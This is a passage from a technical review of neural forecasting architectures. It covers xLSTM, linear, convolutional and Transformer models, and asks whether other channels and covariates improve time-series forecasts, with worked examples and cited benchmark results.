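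The ratio $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of all candidates so far. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and $n = 1$, so the average is 0.5, and a much more relevant candidate of −0.8 arrives. With a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of $e^4 \approx 55$, the average moves to −0.78, almost replacing the old value with the new one. In an ordinary LSTM with a forget gate of 1, the cell state could fall no further than −0.3.

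The ordinary LSTM can in principle also overwrite its content, by closing the forget gate as it writes new content, but a test by Pöppel and colleagues suggests that this is hard in practice. The network reads up to 64 pairs, each made of a vector and a number, and must always output the number paired with the vector most similar to a given one. It therefore has to replace its answer whenever it finds a better match. The LSTM struggled with this, while the new cell did well.

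Exponentials can exceed the largest number a computer can hold, so the cell tracks a running scale, $g_t = \max(\log f_t + g_{t-1}, \log i_t)$, and divides both $c_t$ and $n_t$ by $e^{g_t}$. The scale cancels in the ratio $c_t/n_t$, so the output stays the same.

The **mLSTM** addresses storage and speed. It replaces each cell's single number with a $d \times d$ matrix $C_t$, which works like a lookup table. At each step, the network calculates from the input a value $v_t$ to store and a key $k_t$ under which to store it. Later, a query $q_t$ that resembles the key retrieves the value. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the equations in compact form:

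$$C_t = f_t C_{t-1} + i_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t k_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \frac{C_t q_t}{\max(|n_t^\top q_t|, 1)}$$

With $d = 64$, the memory holds 4,096 numbers instead of 64. The gates, keys and values no longer depend on the previous hidden state, so the computer can calculate them for all steps at once. During training, it can replace the step-by-step recurrence with a few large matrix products, which take more arithmetic but far less time. After training, the network can still update its memory one step at a time.

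The drawback is that the mLSTM's state no longer influences how the cell processes the next input. Pöppel and colleagues argue that some tasks need this influence, such as tracking a situation that changes with each event. The sLSTM retains it, so it must still process the sequence in order, although their optimised code runs it at more than half the speed of the mLSTM. An xLSTM network can stack both kinds of cell.

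Most of the original xLSTM experiments were on language, but forecasting models soon followed. *StoxLSTM* (2025) lists xLSTMTime, P-sLSTM and xLSTM-Mixer as examples. xLSTMTime (2024) was among the first. According to *EMTSF* (2025), it uses the sLSTM for smaller datasets and the mLSTM for larger ones with more variables. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that TiRex, a pretrained forecasting model built on the sLSTM, treats future values as missing inputs instead of feeding its forecasts back in.

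It is not always clear how much of a forecast depends on the xLSTM cell's memory. In *Benchmarking Transformer and xLSTM for Time-Series Forecasting of Heat Consumption* (2026), the network expands the input at each step to 256 numbers, passes it through the xLSTM layers, and joins the outputs of all steps into one list for a direct output layer. With a lookback of 96 and a horizon of 24, that layer would have about 590,000 weights. It has separate weights for each position in the lookback, like a regression on lags, so the cell does not have to carry earlier values forward to the last step.

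## Forecasting the whole horizon at once with linear, convolutional and Transformer networks

An output layer with separate weights for each position in the lookback can forecast without a recurrent cell in front of it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest version, a single weight matrix, in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* Transformers had recently produced better long forecasts than older methods, but the older methods in those comparisons fed their own forecasts back in as inputs. Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the gain came from forecasting all steps directly.

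### One weight matrix

The model is $\hat{y} = Wx + b$, where $x$ holds the past values of one channel and $W$ has one row for each future step. Each row holds the coefficients of a linear regression of that step on the past values. With a lookback of 336 and a horizon of 96, $W$ has $96 \times 336 = 32{,}256$ weights and $b$ has 96 constants, for a total of 32,352 parameters. All channels share these parameters, but each channel's forecast depends only on its own past. Doubling the lookback doubles the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic.

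Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting*, prove that this model can continue any repeating pattern exactly, whatever its shape, if the lookback contains at least one full period. A row only needs to copy the value from one period earlier, as the seasonal naive forecast does. If the lookback contains three periods, the row can copy from any of them, or average all three to reduce noise. On ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the trained weights formed a pattern that repeated every 24 steps.

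Channels with different periods are harder, because one matrix has to serve them all. Li and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix exists if the lookback covers the least common multiple of the periods. For periods of 24 and 25 steps that would be 600 steps, but far fewer will do. The rule

$$y_t = y_{t-24} + y_{t-25} - y_{t-49}$$

is exact for both channels and needs only 49. The real difficulty is that each further period roughly doubles the number of past values in such a rule, and each value brings its own noise. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the single matrix coped with two channels and got steadily worse as they added channels with other periods.

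Giving each channel its own matrix solves this problem. At a horizon of 96, it cut the squared error by 17% on the 21 weather variables but by only 4% on the 321 electricity customers, whose series are more alike.

A linear layer can also continue a straight-line trend exactly, because the formula $y_t + h(y_t - y_{t-1})$ is linear. Yet when Li and colleagues trained one on a simulated trend, it forecast badly. The difficulty is evidently in learning the right weights by gradient descent, and small errors in them matter more as the series moves away from its old level. If the weights in a row add up to 0.98 instead of 1, the forecast falls 2 units short at a level of 100 and 20 units short at a level of 1,000.

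### NLinear and DLinear

Zeng and colleagues offer two variants that treat the level separately. **NLinear** subtracts the last value from the whole lookback, applies the matrix, and adds it back. **DLinear** splits the lookback into a trend (a 25-step moving average) and a remainder, applies a separate matrix to each, and adds the results.

The example below applies both to a lookback of four values, with made-up weights and a three-step moving average. Each average includes the value on either side, so DLinear extends the lookback by repeating its first and last values.

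| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Forecast for step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 26 | 23 | 29 | |
| NLinear: value minus 29 | −9 | −3 | −6 | 0 | |
| NLinear: weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −4.5 + 29 = **24.5** |
| DLinear: trend | 22 | 23 | 26 | 27 | |
| DLinear: trend weight | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 28 |
| DLinear: remainder | −2 | 3 | −3 | 2 | |
| DLinear: remainder weight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3, so 28 − 3 = **25** |

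Adding 1,000 to every value in the lookback raises NLinear's forecast by exactly 1,000. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) proves that NLinear can express all linear models whose weights sum to 1 in every row, and no others. This constraint prevents the shortfall described above, but it also prevents the forecast from returning to a fixed average unless the lookback shows where that average is.

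DLinear has twice as many parameters as the plain model, 64,704 in the example, but Toner and Darlow show that it can express nothing new. A moving average is itself a matrix, $D$, so with matrices $B$ for the remainder and $C$ for the trend, the forecast is

$$B(x - Dx) + CDx = (B - BD + CD)\,x$$

which is one matrix again. (Setting $B = C$ gives back any plain linear model.) The split can only change which weights gradient descent arrives at in the time it has. Even that may be no advantage, since linear regression has an exact solution that needs no gradient descent, and in 72% of their test settings the exact solution forecast better than the trained models.

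Like any linear regression on lags, these models apply the same weights in a calm week as in a turbulent one. Zeng and colleagues concede that a single linear layer also struggles with change points, where a series abruptly starts to behave differently. Overcoming these limits requires a nonlinear network.

### Convolutions that skip steps

A convolution slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the series. At every position it multiplies the nearby values by the weights and adds them up. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, describe a general design of this kind, the temporal convolutional network or TCN. Its basic operation at step $s$ is

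$$F(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i)\, x_{s - d \cdot i}$$

where $k$ is the length of the filter and $d$, the dilation, is the gap between the values it uses. With $k=3$ and $d=4$, the filter combines the current value with those 4 and 8 steps back. It never uses later values, which makes the convolution *causal*.

One layer reaches back $(k-1)d$ steps. Stacking layers adds up their reach, and doubling the dilation each time makes the total grow very fast. Bai and colleagues put two convolutions with the same dilation into each block, so $n$ blocks with dilations 1, 2, 4 and so on cover

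$$1 + 2(k-1)(2^n - 1)$$

steps, including the current one. With filters of length 3, three blocks cover 29 steps, six cover 253 (enough for a week of hourly data) and seven cover 509. A full year of hourly data takes twelve. Without dilation, covering a lookback of 336 would take 84 blocks.

Each block also adds its input to its output, so its layers only have to learn a correction. This *residual connection* makes deep stacks easier to train. Between the convolutions, a nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero.

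At each step, a TCN takes in all channels and produces a list of features. A linear layer can then turn the last step's features into a forecast for the whole horizon. The computation in each block grows in proportion to the lookback, and each doubling of the lookback adds one more block. Unlike an LSTM, a TCN processes all steps in parallel, and in the seven-block example the gradient passes back through 14 layers instead of 336 time steps. When forecasting, however, the TCN must keep the raw values of the last 509 steps, whereas an LSTM keeps only its state.

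Because a TCN slides the same filter along the whole series, it can recognise a shape, such as a sharp morning rise, wherever it occurs in the lookback, whereas a weight matrix would have to learn the shape separately for every position. But a TCN cannot use values beyond the reach of its stacked layers, and Bai and colleagues warn that a network designed for a task with short memory may do poorly on one with long memory. Their TCN beat LSTMs on music, text and artificial memory tests, which is encouraging for forecasting but not direct evidence about it.

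### Attention, and why single time steps make poor tokens

Attention uses the data to determine which steps to combine, instead of fixing them in advance as convolutions do. It works on *tokens*, each a list of numbers that represents one piece of the input, such as a word in a language model. The network calculates a query, a key and a value from each token, as in the mLSTM, but it stores every token's key and value separately instead of merging them into one matrix.

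To update a token, the network compares its query with the keys of all tokens. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the weighted average of the values:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each token has one row in each of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ is the length of a key. If a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With values of 10, 20 and 30, the weighted average is 14.2. If the scores were 0, 1 and 2 instead, the average would be 25.8. A linear layer also forms weighted sums, but its weights stay the same for every input.

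A Transformer layer runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel. It then passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network, which is two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. Only attention moves information from one token to another. The average does not depend on the order of the tokens, so the network has to add a position code to each one.

A time series has no natural unit like the word in text, as the review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out. The first Transformers for forecasting treated each time step as a token, usually containing the values of all channels. This choice of token has two drawbacks.

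The first is the amount of computation. With $L$ tokens, attention needs $L \times L$ scores in every head and layer. A lookback of 336 gives 112,896 scores, and a year of hourly data gives 77 million. Researchers responded with variants that calculate only some of the scores or approximate them, but the savings often did not appear in practice. On the electricity data, with a lookback of 96 and a horizon of 720, Zeng and colleagues measured 0.4 milliseconds per forecast for DLinear, 26.8 for a plain Transformer and 49.3 for Informer, one of the best-known variants. Informer did use about a third less memory than the plain Transformer.

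The second drawback is that a single time step carries little meaning. A demand of 430 megawatts may occur as demand rises in the morning or falls in the evening, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Attention compares tokens by their content, so it has little to compare when each token is a single time step. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) add in *iTransformer* that a token containing all channels mixes different kinds of measurements, which may respond to the same event at different times.

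Zeng and colleagues randomly shuffled the time steps of the input. On ETTh1, the linear model's error rose by 81%, as expected when order matters, but Informer's rose by only 2%. Informer's position codes were evidently not enough to make it use the order.

### Patches

PatchTST, the network from *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, makes tokens from short stretches of a series instead. It forecasts as follows:

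1. It separates the channels and handles each on its own, with the same parameters for all.
2. It subtracts the mean of the lookback and divides by its standard deviation.
3. It cuts the lookback into patches of 16 steps that start 8 steps apart, after repeating the last value 8 times at the end.
4. It multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a token of, say, 128 numbers, and adds a position code.
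5. The tokens pass through several Transformer layers.
6. A linear layer turns all the tokens together into the whole horizon, and the network reverses step 2.

For a lookback $L$, patch length $P$ and stride $S$, the number of tokens is $\lfloor (L-P)/S \rfloor + 2$. A lookback of 336 gives 42 tokens instead of 336, which reduces the number of attention scores from 112,896 to 1,764, a factor of 64. The number of scores still grows with the square of the lookback. The 64 "words" in the paper's title are the tokens from a lookback of 512.

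Training speeds up by less than a factor of 64 because computation in the rest of the network falls only in proportion to the number of tokens. On road traffic data from 862 sensors, patches cut the training time from 10,040 to 464 seconds, a factor of 22. On the weather data, the factor was 4.

The traffic data also show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the longer lookback that patches make affordable. All four versions below handle each channel separately and forecast 96 steps:

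| Lookback | Tokens | How the network forms tokens | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 96 | one per step | 0.518 |
| 380 | 96 | one per step, using every fourth step | 0.447 |
| 336 | 336 | one per step | 0.397 |
| 336 | 42 | patches | 0.367 |

The second row has the same number of tokens as the first, so its lower error comes from the longer history. Lengthening the lookback from 96 to 336 steps reduced the error by 0.121, and switching to patches reduced it by a further 0.030.

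Besides speeding up the model, patches seem to help the feed-forward network extract properties such as variance. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, tested where in PatchTST such properties become available to a linear output layer. The variance depends on squares of the values, so no linear layer can calculate it from the raw patch. They trained linear readouts on the tokens before and after each component. In the first layer, the feed-forward network improved the readouts' accuracy by 20 percentage points on average and attention by 6. With one value per token, the feed-forward network's contribution fell to 2 points. The feed-forward network works on each token separately, and a single value has no variance.

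PatchTST may not need attention. When Kim and Kim trained it without attention on eight datasets, the average error rose by only 2%. The patches could then combine only in the final linear layer. With 42 tokens of 128 numbers and a horizon of 96, that layer has 516,192 parameters, sixteen times as many as the single-matrix model. Li and colleagues went further and left everything before the output layer at its random starting values. On ETTh1 with a horizon of 336, the error was 0.429, compared with 0.431 for the fully trained network. On these datasets, most of the forecasting seems to take place in the last layer.

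The best patch length depends on how much data the network trains on. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) found that PatchTST's accuracy hardly changed with patch length, even when one patch covered the whole lookback and left attention with only one token. For networks trained on large collections of series, short patches do better. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that, with a lookback of 2,048 steps, patches of 8 steps gave the lowest error on 57 of 97 tasks, and patches of 64 on only 10. The differences can be small, though. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), lengthening the patches from 8 to 32 steps raised the error by about 1% but cut the number of tokens from 1,024 to 256.

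Patches suit patterns that depend on the shape of a stretch of the series, such as a steep rise or a spell of rough weather, better than they suit fine detail. *Zeus* (2026) describes an extreme case, a series whose period equals the patch length. If the patches don't overlap, they are all identical and attention cannot distinguish them. This does little harm if the series only repeats itself, because every patch contains the full cycle. It matters more if a slower change is hidden in small differences between the patches.

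### One token per channel

iTransformer takes the idea of longer patches to its limit and turns the whole lookback of one channel into a single token. A learned layer maps the 336 past values to a list of, say, 512 numbers. Attention then works between channels instead of between time steps, the feed-forward network processes each channel's token, and a final layer turns each token into that channel's forecast. The network needs no position code for time, because the first layer has separate weights for each position in the lookback.

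The number of scores now depends on the number of channels. For the 321 electricity customers, one head in one layer needs:

| Token | Scores, lookback 336 | Scores, lookback 672 |
|---|---|---|
| One time step, all channels together | 112,896 | 451,584 |
| One time step, each channel separately | 36,239,616 | 144,958,464 |
| One patch, each channel separately (PatchTST) | 566,244 | 2,264,976 |
| One whole channel (iTransformer) | 103,041 | 103,041 |

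PatchTST needs much less computation than the same model without patches, but no less than the early Transformers, because it repeats the calculation for every channel. In iTransformer, only the first layer grows with the lookback, and it grows linearly. iTransformer needs much more computation when there are many channels. For example, the 862 traffic sensors require 862 × 862 = 743,044 attention scores.

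Like the single-matrix model, iTransformer applies fixed weights to each position in a channel's lookback, but it then adds nonlinear layers. Cycles that fit in the lookback are therefore easy to model. A shape that can appear anywhere in the lookback is harder for iTransformer than for a TCN, because the first layer has to learn it separately at each position. With only one channel, attention has a single token, so the network reduces to an ordinary feed-forward network. The next section discusses whether letting channels influence each other helps.

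Liu and colleagues suggest that dividing a series into patches makes rapid fluctuations harder to capture. On traffic data recorded every five minutes, PatchTST's average error was 0.217 and iTransformer's was 0.119. But iTransformer, unlike PatchTST, also had access to data from neighbouring sensors, so this comparison cannot show that patches caused PatchTST's higher error.

Attention between channels also has a cheaper substitute. Yue, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OLinear*, replace it with a matrix of positive weights that add up to 1 in each row, like attention weights, but stay fixed after training. This takes about half the arithmetic. It also ties the network to one set of channels, whereas iTransformer can accept a different number of channels after training. (Despite its name, OLinear is not a linear model, since it has nonlinear layers too.)

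### Mixing several time scales

Without attention over time, a network can be a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists only of linear layers with nonlinear functions between them. *TimeMixer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that hourly traffic shows daily patterns, while daily totals of the same traffic show holidays. It therefore gives an MLP several versions of the lookback at once, each at a different time resolution.

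TimeMixer first averages neighbouring pairs of values, then pairs of those averages, and so on. A lookback of 96 hours becomes four series of 96, 48, 24 and 12 values, the last with one value for every eight hours. It then splits each series into a trend and a seasonal part with a moving average, as DLinear does, and passes information between the scales in opposite directions:

- Seasonal parts pass from fine to coarse. A weekly cycle consists of seven daily ones, so the detail helps to build up the longer cycle.
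- Trends pass from coarse to fine. The coarse series shows the general direction with less noise, which then guides the finer ones.

Each transfer is a pair of linear layers along the time axis with a nonlinear function between them. The first transfer of seasonal information turns 96 values into 48 and adds them to the 48 already at the next coarser scale. After several rounds, one linear layer at each scale forecasts the whole horizon, and TimeMixer adds the four forecasts. For a horizon of 96, these four layers have only $(96+48+24+12) \times 96 = 17{,}280$ weights, plus constants. The transfer layers grow faster because both their input and their output lengthen with the lookback, so doubling the lookback roughly quadruples their weights.

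The coarse series add no information to the original lookback, since an average is a weighted sum and a single matrix could use the same averages. Any advantage TimeMixer has must come from the nonlinear functions and from a structure that makes slow patterns easy to find. It suits series that combine short cycles with longer swings, such as traffic or electricity demand. However, averaging over eight hours shrinks a one-hour spike of 80 units to 10, so only the finest scale shows its full height.

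## Whether other series and outside variables improve a forecast

A model is channel-independent if its forecast for one channel doesn't depend on the past of the other channels, and channel-dependent if it uses the past of every channel. PatchTST is channel-independent and iTransformer is channel-dependent. Channel-independent models often forecast at least as well as channel-dependent ones, even though they don't use all the available information.

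In *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) compared channel-dependent models, which take in all channels at once, with channel-independent models, which apply one shared function to each channel. They trained both versions of seven kinds of model, from linear regression and boosted trees to DeepAR and Informer, on nine datasets. The channel-independent version's squared error was more than 10% lower in 95 of 120 comparisons and more than 10% higher in only 9. For electricity use 96 hours ahead, a linear model had an error of 0.444 with all 321 channels as input and 0.196 with one shared function. The exceptions for linear models were the weather data (0.165 with all channels, 0.202 with the shared function) and weekly influenza records.

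### Counting the weights

A full linear map connects every past value of every channel to every future value of every channel. For the 321 electricity customers, with a lookback of 336 and a horizon of 96, it needs

$$(321 \times 336) \times (321 \times 96) \approx 3.3 \text{ billion}$$

weights. The shared map needs 32,256.

The training period, 70% of the record, yields 17,981 windows. In the full map, each future value depends on 107,856 weights, six times the number of windows. Infinitely many settings of these weights therefore fit the training data perfectly, including its noise. Han and colleagues found training errors of zero on datasets with many channels. The shared map has only 336 weights for each future step and can learn them from all customers' windows, which provide 5.8 million heavily overlapping examples.

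Extra channels are costly even when there are few of them. If a linear regression has $p$ weights and trains on $n$ independent examples with normally distributed inputs, its expected squared error on new data is about

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{n}{n-p}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error that would remain with perfect weights. Take the transformer data, which have seven channels. A year of hourly readings gives 8,329 windows. A regression on one channel's own past has 336 weights and an error of $1.04\sigma^2$. With all seven channels it has 2,352 weights and an error of $1.39\sigma^2$. The other six channels would have to lower $\sigma^2$ by a quarter just to break even. Overlapping windows probably raise that price, while a penalty on large weights can lower it.

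The comparison by Han and colleagues changes two things at once, because the channel-independent version doesn't use the other channels and also shares its weights. But when Li and colleagues gave each electricity customer separate weights, still without using the other customers' data, the error fell slightly. So the full map's poor result on that dataset probably comes from the weights between channels rather than the lack of sharing.

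Han and colleagues' further explanation is that series change between the training and test periods. The best shared map depends only on the autocorrelation (how closely values resemble those a given number of steps earlier) averaged over all channels, while the full map depends on each channel's autocorrelation and on the correlations between channels. The average is steadier than the individual values, and in the electricity data its squared change was 500 times smaller than that of the least stable customer.

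Subtracting each channel's last value, as NLinear does, and penalising large weights reduced the full map's error on 15-minute transformer data from 0.404 to 0.311, below the shared map's 0.354. With a negligible penalty the error was 0.315, so the subtraction accounted for most of the improvement. The shared map was not given the same changes, so the result is only weak evidence that the other channels helped.

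### Cheaper ways to join channels

One way to save weights is to handle time and channels separately. Let $X$ be the lookback, with one row for each past step and one column for each channel. The forecast is then

$$\hat{Y} = A X B$$

where $A$ combines time steps and $B$ combines channels. With the same electricity data, $A$ has 32,256 weights and $B$ has 103,041. The saving comes at a price: every channel affects a target with the same pattern of delays, multiplied by a single number. If one river gauge runs 3 hours ahead of the target and another 14 hours ahead, this model cannot represent both.

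TSMixer (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) loosens the restriction by repeating the two operations with nonlinear functions in between. A time-mixing layer combines the steps within each channel, using the same weights for all channels. A channel-mixing layer then combines the channels at each step, using the same weights for all steps. Both layers have residual connections, so the network can keep useless mixing close to zero. With 64 hidden units for channel mixing, one such block and the final output layer have about 186,000 weights. Chen and colleagues found that channel mixing helped little on the standard long-horizon datasets but significantly on M5, a large retail dataset whose inputs include selling prices.

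A model can also use other series through attention between channels, as iTransformer does. Crossformer, also a Transformer, combines this with attention over time. It cuts each channel into segments and alternates between comparing segments within each channel and comparing channels.

Graph networks make use of knowledge about which channels are connected. On a road network, each sensor is a node with links to its neighbours. A layer updates the features $h_i$ of sensor $i$ from those of its neighbours $N(i)$:

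$$h_i' = \varphi\Big(W_0 h_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} a_{ij} W_1 h_j\Big)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link, $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function, and all sensors share $W_0$ and $W_1$. If each of the 862 traffic sensors has four neighbours, the model processes 3,448 links, whereas iTransformer computes 743,044 attention scores. Each additional layer carries information one link further, which suits traffic forecasting because congestion spreads along roads. Where no map exists, a neural network can learn the links. *What If We Let Forecasting Forget?* (2026) proposes MS-FLOW, which chooses a few links for each input to keep out spurious correlations.

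### Tuned lookbacks and simulated systems

The small benefit from joining channels could mean that the networks do it badly, or that the usual datasets contain little cross-channel information. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*. They built channel-independent and channel-dependent versions of four networks. They added joint attention over the patches of all channels to PatchTST, and removed the parts that mix channels from TSMixer, Crossformer and TimeMixer. They tested DLinear and iTransformer only in their original forms.

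They tested horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. For each combination of network, dataset and horizon, an automatic search tried 20 settings on the validation period. Each setting included a lookback of 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps. The final errors are averages over five random starts.

Tuning the lookback changes how models rank. Many papers fix it at 96, including the original evaluation of iTransformer, in which iTransformer did better than PatchTST. With tuned lookbacks, PatchTST had the lower average error on five of the six standard datasets with results for both. Channel-independent models generally did best with longer lookbacks than channel-dependent ones did. This is expected from the counting argument, at least for linear models. Each extra past step adds one weight per future value to a shared map, but a full map needs one for every series, which is 321 for the electricity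 data.

The table shows the number of datasets on which each version had the lower average error across the four horizons. The seven standard datasets are weather, electricity, traffic and four sets of readings from electrical transformers.

| Network | Standard: independent | Standard: dependent | Simulated: independent | Simulated: dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| TSMixer | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
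| Crossformer | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| TimeMixer | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **22** | **6** | **6** | **18** |

Abdelmalak and colleagues report that the channel-independent version won 21 of 28 comparisons on the standard datasets, but averaging their published errors gives it 22. In three of the 28, all on the traffic data, one version won because the other ran out of memory. The channel-independent version won 21 of the 25 comparisons in which both versions ran.

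The simulated data come from six chaotic systems of differential equations, including a double pendulum and a model of cell division, with 60,000 time steps each. The variables in these systems certainly interact. In the cell model, for instance, production of one protein slows as an enzyme becomes more active. Channel-dependent versions did better in 18 of 24 comparisons.

Using all channels gave Crossformer only a limited advantage on the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection in the air. At a horizon of 96 steps, its error was 0.266 with all channels and 0.331 when it forecast each channel separately. At 720 steps, where chaos makes any forecast nearly hopeless, the errors were 0.914 and 0.920. At the shorter horizon, even the channel-independent Crossformer beat every other network in the study, including those that used all channels, so the design of the network mattered more than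 access to the other variables. A theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981 helps explain why forecasts from a single channel can be this accurate. It implies that, in a deterministic system without noise, a long enough record of one variable generally determines the state of the whole system. With the other channels as input, the network does not have to reconstruct that state from one variable's history.

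Abdelmalak and colleagues also measured the dependence between channels with Granger tests. Such a test fits one regression on a channel's own past and another that adds the past of a second channel. It then calculates

$$F = \frac{(E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{both}})/q}{E_{\text{both}}/(n-k)}$$

where the $E$ terms are sums of squared errors, $q$ is the number of added lags, $n$ the number of examples and $k$ the number of coefficients in the larger regression. A value near 1 means that the second channel helps no more than random numbers would.

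With 30 lags, the average $F$ was 1,379 for the Lorenz system, 4.3 for electricity and 1.9 for the electrical-transformer dataset ETTh1. With 192 lags, it was still 126 for Lorenz but only 1.2 for electricity and 1.07 for ETTh1. Only six of 40 datasets in the Monash collection, a public archive of forecasting data, scored above 10.

Abdelmalak and colleagues conclude that a long lookback makes the other channels nearly redundant on standard data. That is plausible, but their tests used only the first 1,000 steps of each record, which leaves little power when the test includes 192 lags of two channels. Even at that setting, 43% of the electricity pairs passed, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The test scores also poorly predict where joint modelling improves forecasts. Three of the six simulated systems scored about as low as electricity and traffic at 30 lags, yet channel-dependent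 networks mostly performed better on them.

### Covariates help more than other channels

Shchur and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on the fev-bench collection by running the same trained model with and without each kind of input. They used Chronos-2, Toto and TabPFN-TS, three pretrained forecasters, which are networks trained on large collections of series and then applied to new ones. The skill score is the share by which a model reduces the error of the seasonal naive forecast, where the error covers the forecast's quantiles as well as its centre.

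| Model | Added input | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Cut in the model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Other channels | 35 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 1% |
| Toto-1.0 | Other channels | 35 | 54.1% | 54.7% | 1% |
| Chronos-2 | Covariates | 42 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | Covariates | 42 | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |

The 42 tasks are those with covariates that change over time. The two sets of tasks differ, so part of the gap may come from the datasets. But there is good reason to expect a gap, because other channels, like the target, are known only up to the forecast origin, while a covariate known in advance describes the forecast horizon. For example, a forecaster can't learn from past sales that a shop has planned a promotion for next Tuesday. The ablation does not separate covariates known in advance from those known only in the past, but TabPFN-TS, which can use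 only the former, gained the most.

The benefit of a covariate depends on its future values being right. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, simulated a covariate that moved with the target. Chronos-2 had an average error of 0.80 without the covariate and 0.59 with its correct future values. When they kept the covariate's history but replaced its future values with those of an unrelated series, the error rose to 1.26. A classical statistical model did almost as badly, at 1.24, and any model that has learned to use a covariate runs the same risk.

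Many covariates have to be forecast themselves. Predicting a wind turbine's output from wind speed, for example, requires first predicting the wind speed. Choi, Jang and colleagues had Chronos-2 forecast both, then fed its central forecast of wind speed back in as if it were known. The ranges meant to contain the actual output 80% of the time then contained it only 46% of the time, compared with 72% for the original joint forecast. When they instead drew 100 possible paths for the wind speed and combined the resulting forecasts, coverage rose to 65%.

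### When another channel can help

The clearest case is a channel that runs ahead of the target. Suppose that

$$y_t = 0.8\,x_{t-8} + 0.6\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $x$ and $\varepsilon$ are pure noise with a variance of 1. The target's own past is useless, and the best forecast without $x$ has an average absolute error of about 0.80. With the past of $x$, the error for the next eight steps falls to 0.48. From the ninth step on, the forecast would need values of $x$ that do not exist yet, so it is back at 0.80. A channel with a lead of 8 steps can therefore do little for a horizon of 720, unless it also helps to forecast its own future.

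A series that leads the target can improve its forecast. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two gauges 100 miles apart on the Delaware River, one leading the other by roughly 14 hours. For forecasts 14 hours ahead, adding the leading gauge cut the error of an 840-parameter DLinear model by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69. Chronos-2 had a lower error without the leading gauge but improved by only 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74, so the much smaller DLinear model caught up with it.

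Pretrained forecasters can fail to use another channel even when it fully determines the target. In one test by Choi, Jang and colleagues, the target was an exact copy of another channel, delayed by 8 or 16 steps. A sparse linear regression fitted to the same lookback forecast the target almost without error. Four of the five pretrained forecasters, including Google's TimesFM-3, did about as well as they would have without the other channel. Only Chronos-2 used it well. On simulated random walks, however, Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that Chronos-2 hardly benefited from a leading copy of the target, so its ability seems to depend on the kind of series. The small gains from joint modelling on fev-bench may therefore understate how much useful information the other channels contain.

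Another channel can also help when the target's own history is noisy or short. If nine thermometers in the same room each have an independent random error of 3 degrees, their average has an error of 1 degree. Averaging the last nine readings from one thermometer would be just as accurate, but only if it already had nine readings and the temperature stayed constant while it took them. The other eight thermometers therefore help most when the temperature changes quickly or the record has just begun.

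Choi, Jang and colleagues simulated this situation with several noisy views of one hidden state. TimesFM-3 kept improving as they added views, while the benefit to Chronos-2 shrank beyond a moderate number. The error of Chronos-2 also rose steadily as they added exact duplicates of a channel.

Correlation is a poor way to find useful channels. Sales at two shops may rise together every Saturday, but each shop's own past sales already show that pattern. The most strongly correlated channels also change with the forecast horizon. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (Choi, Park and Cho, 2026) found almost no overlap between the ten road sensors most closely correlated with a given sensor one step ahead and the ten most closely correlated 48 steps ahead. Choosing channels separately for each horizon improved a linear regression in 21 of 32 cases, with a mean gain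 of 5% and a median of 1%. Restricting one layer of iTransformer's attention to channels chosen this way gave an average gain of only 0.2%.

Checking which channels a trained network relies on doesn't show whether those channels improve the forecast. When Choi, Park and Cho replaced the history of all the other channels with history from a different time, iTransformer's squared error rose by 16% on average. This shows that the network uses the other channels, but a network trained without them might have forecast just as well. The rankings of channels by importance were also practically uncorrelated between iTransformer, TimesNet (a convolutional network) and TimeMixer. To find out whether a channel helps, a forecaster has to train the model with and without it and compare the errors on the validation period. Choi, Park and Cho also tried keeping a finished channel-independent forecast and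 letting the other channels add only a correction of limited size, which lowered the error in 12 of 16 cases.

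## Training one network on many series, and pretrained forecasters

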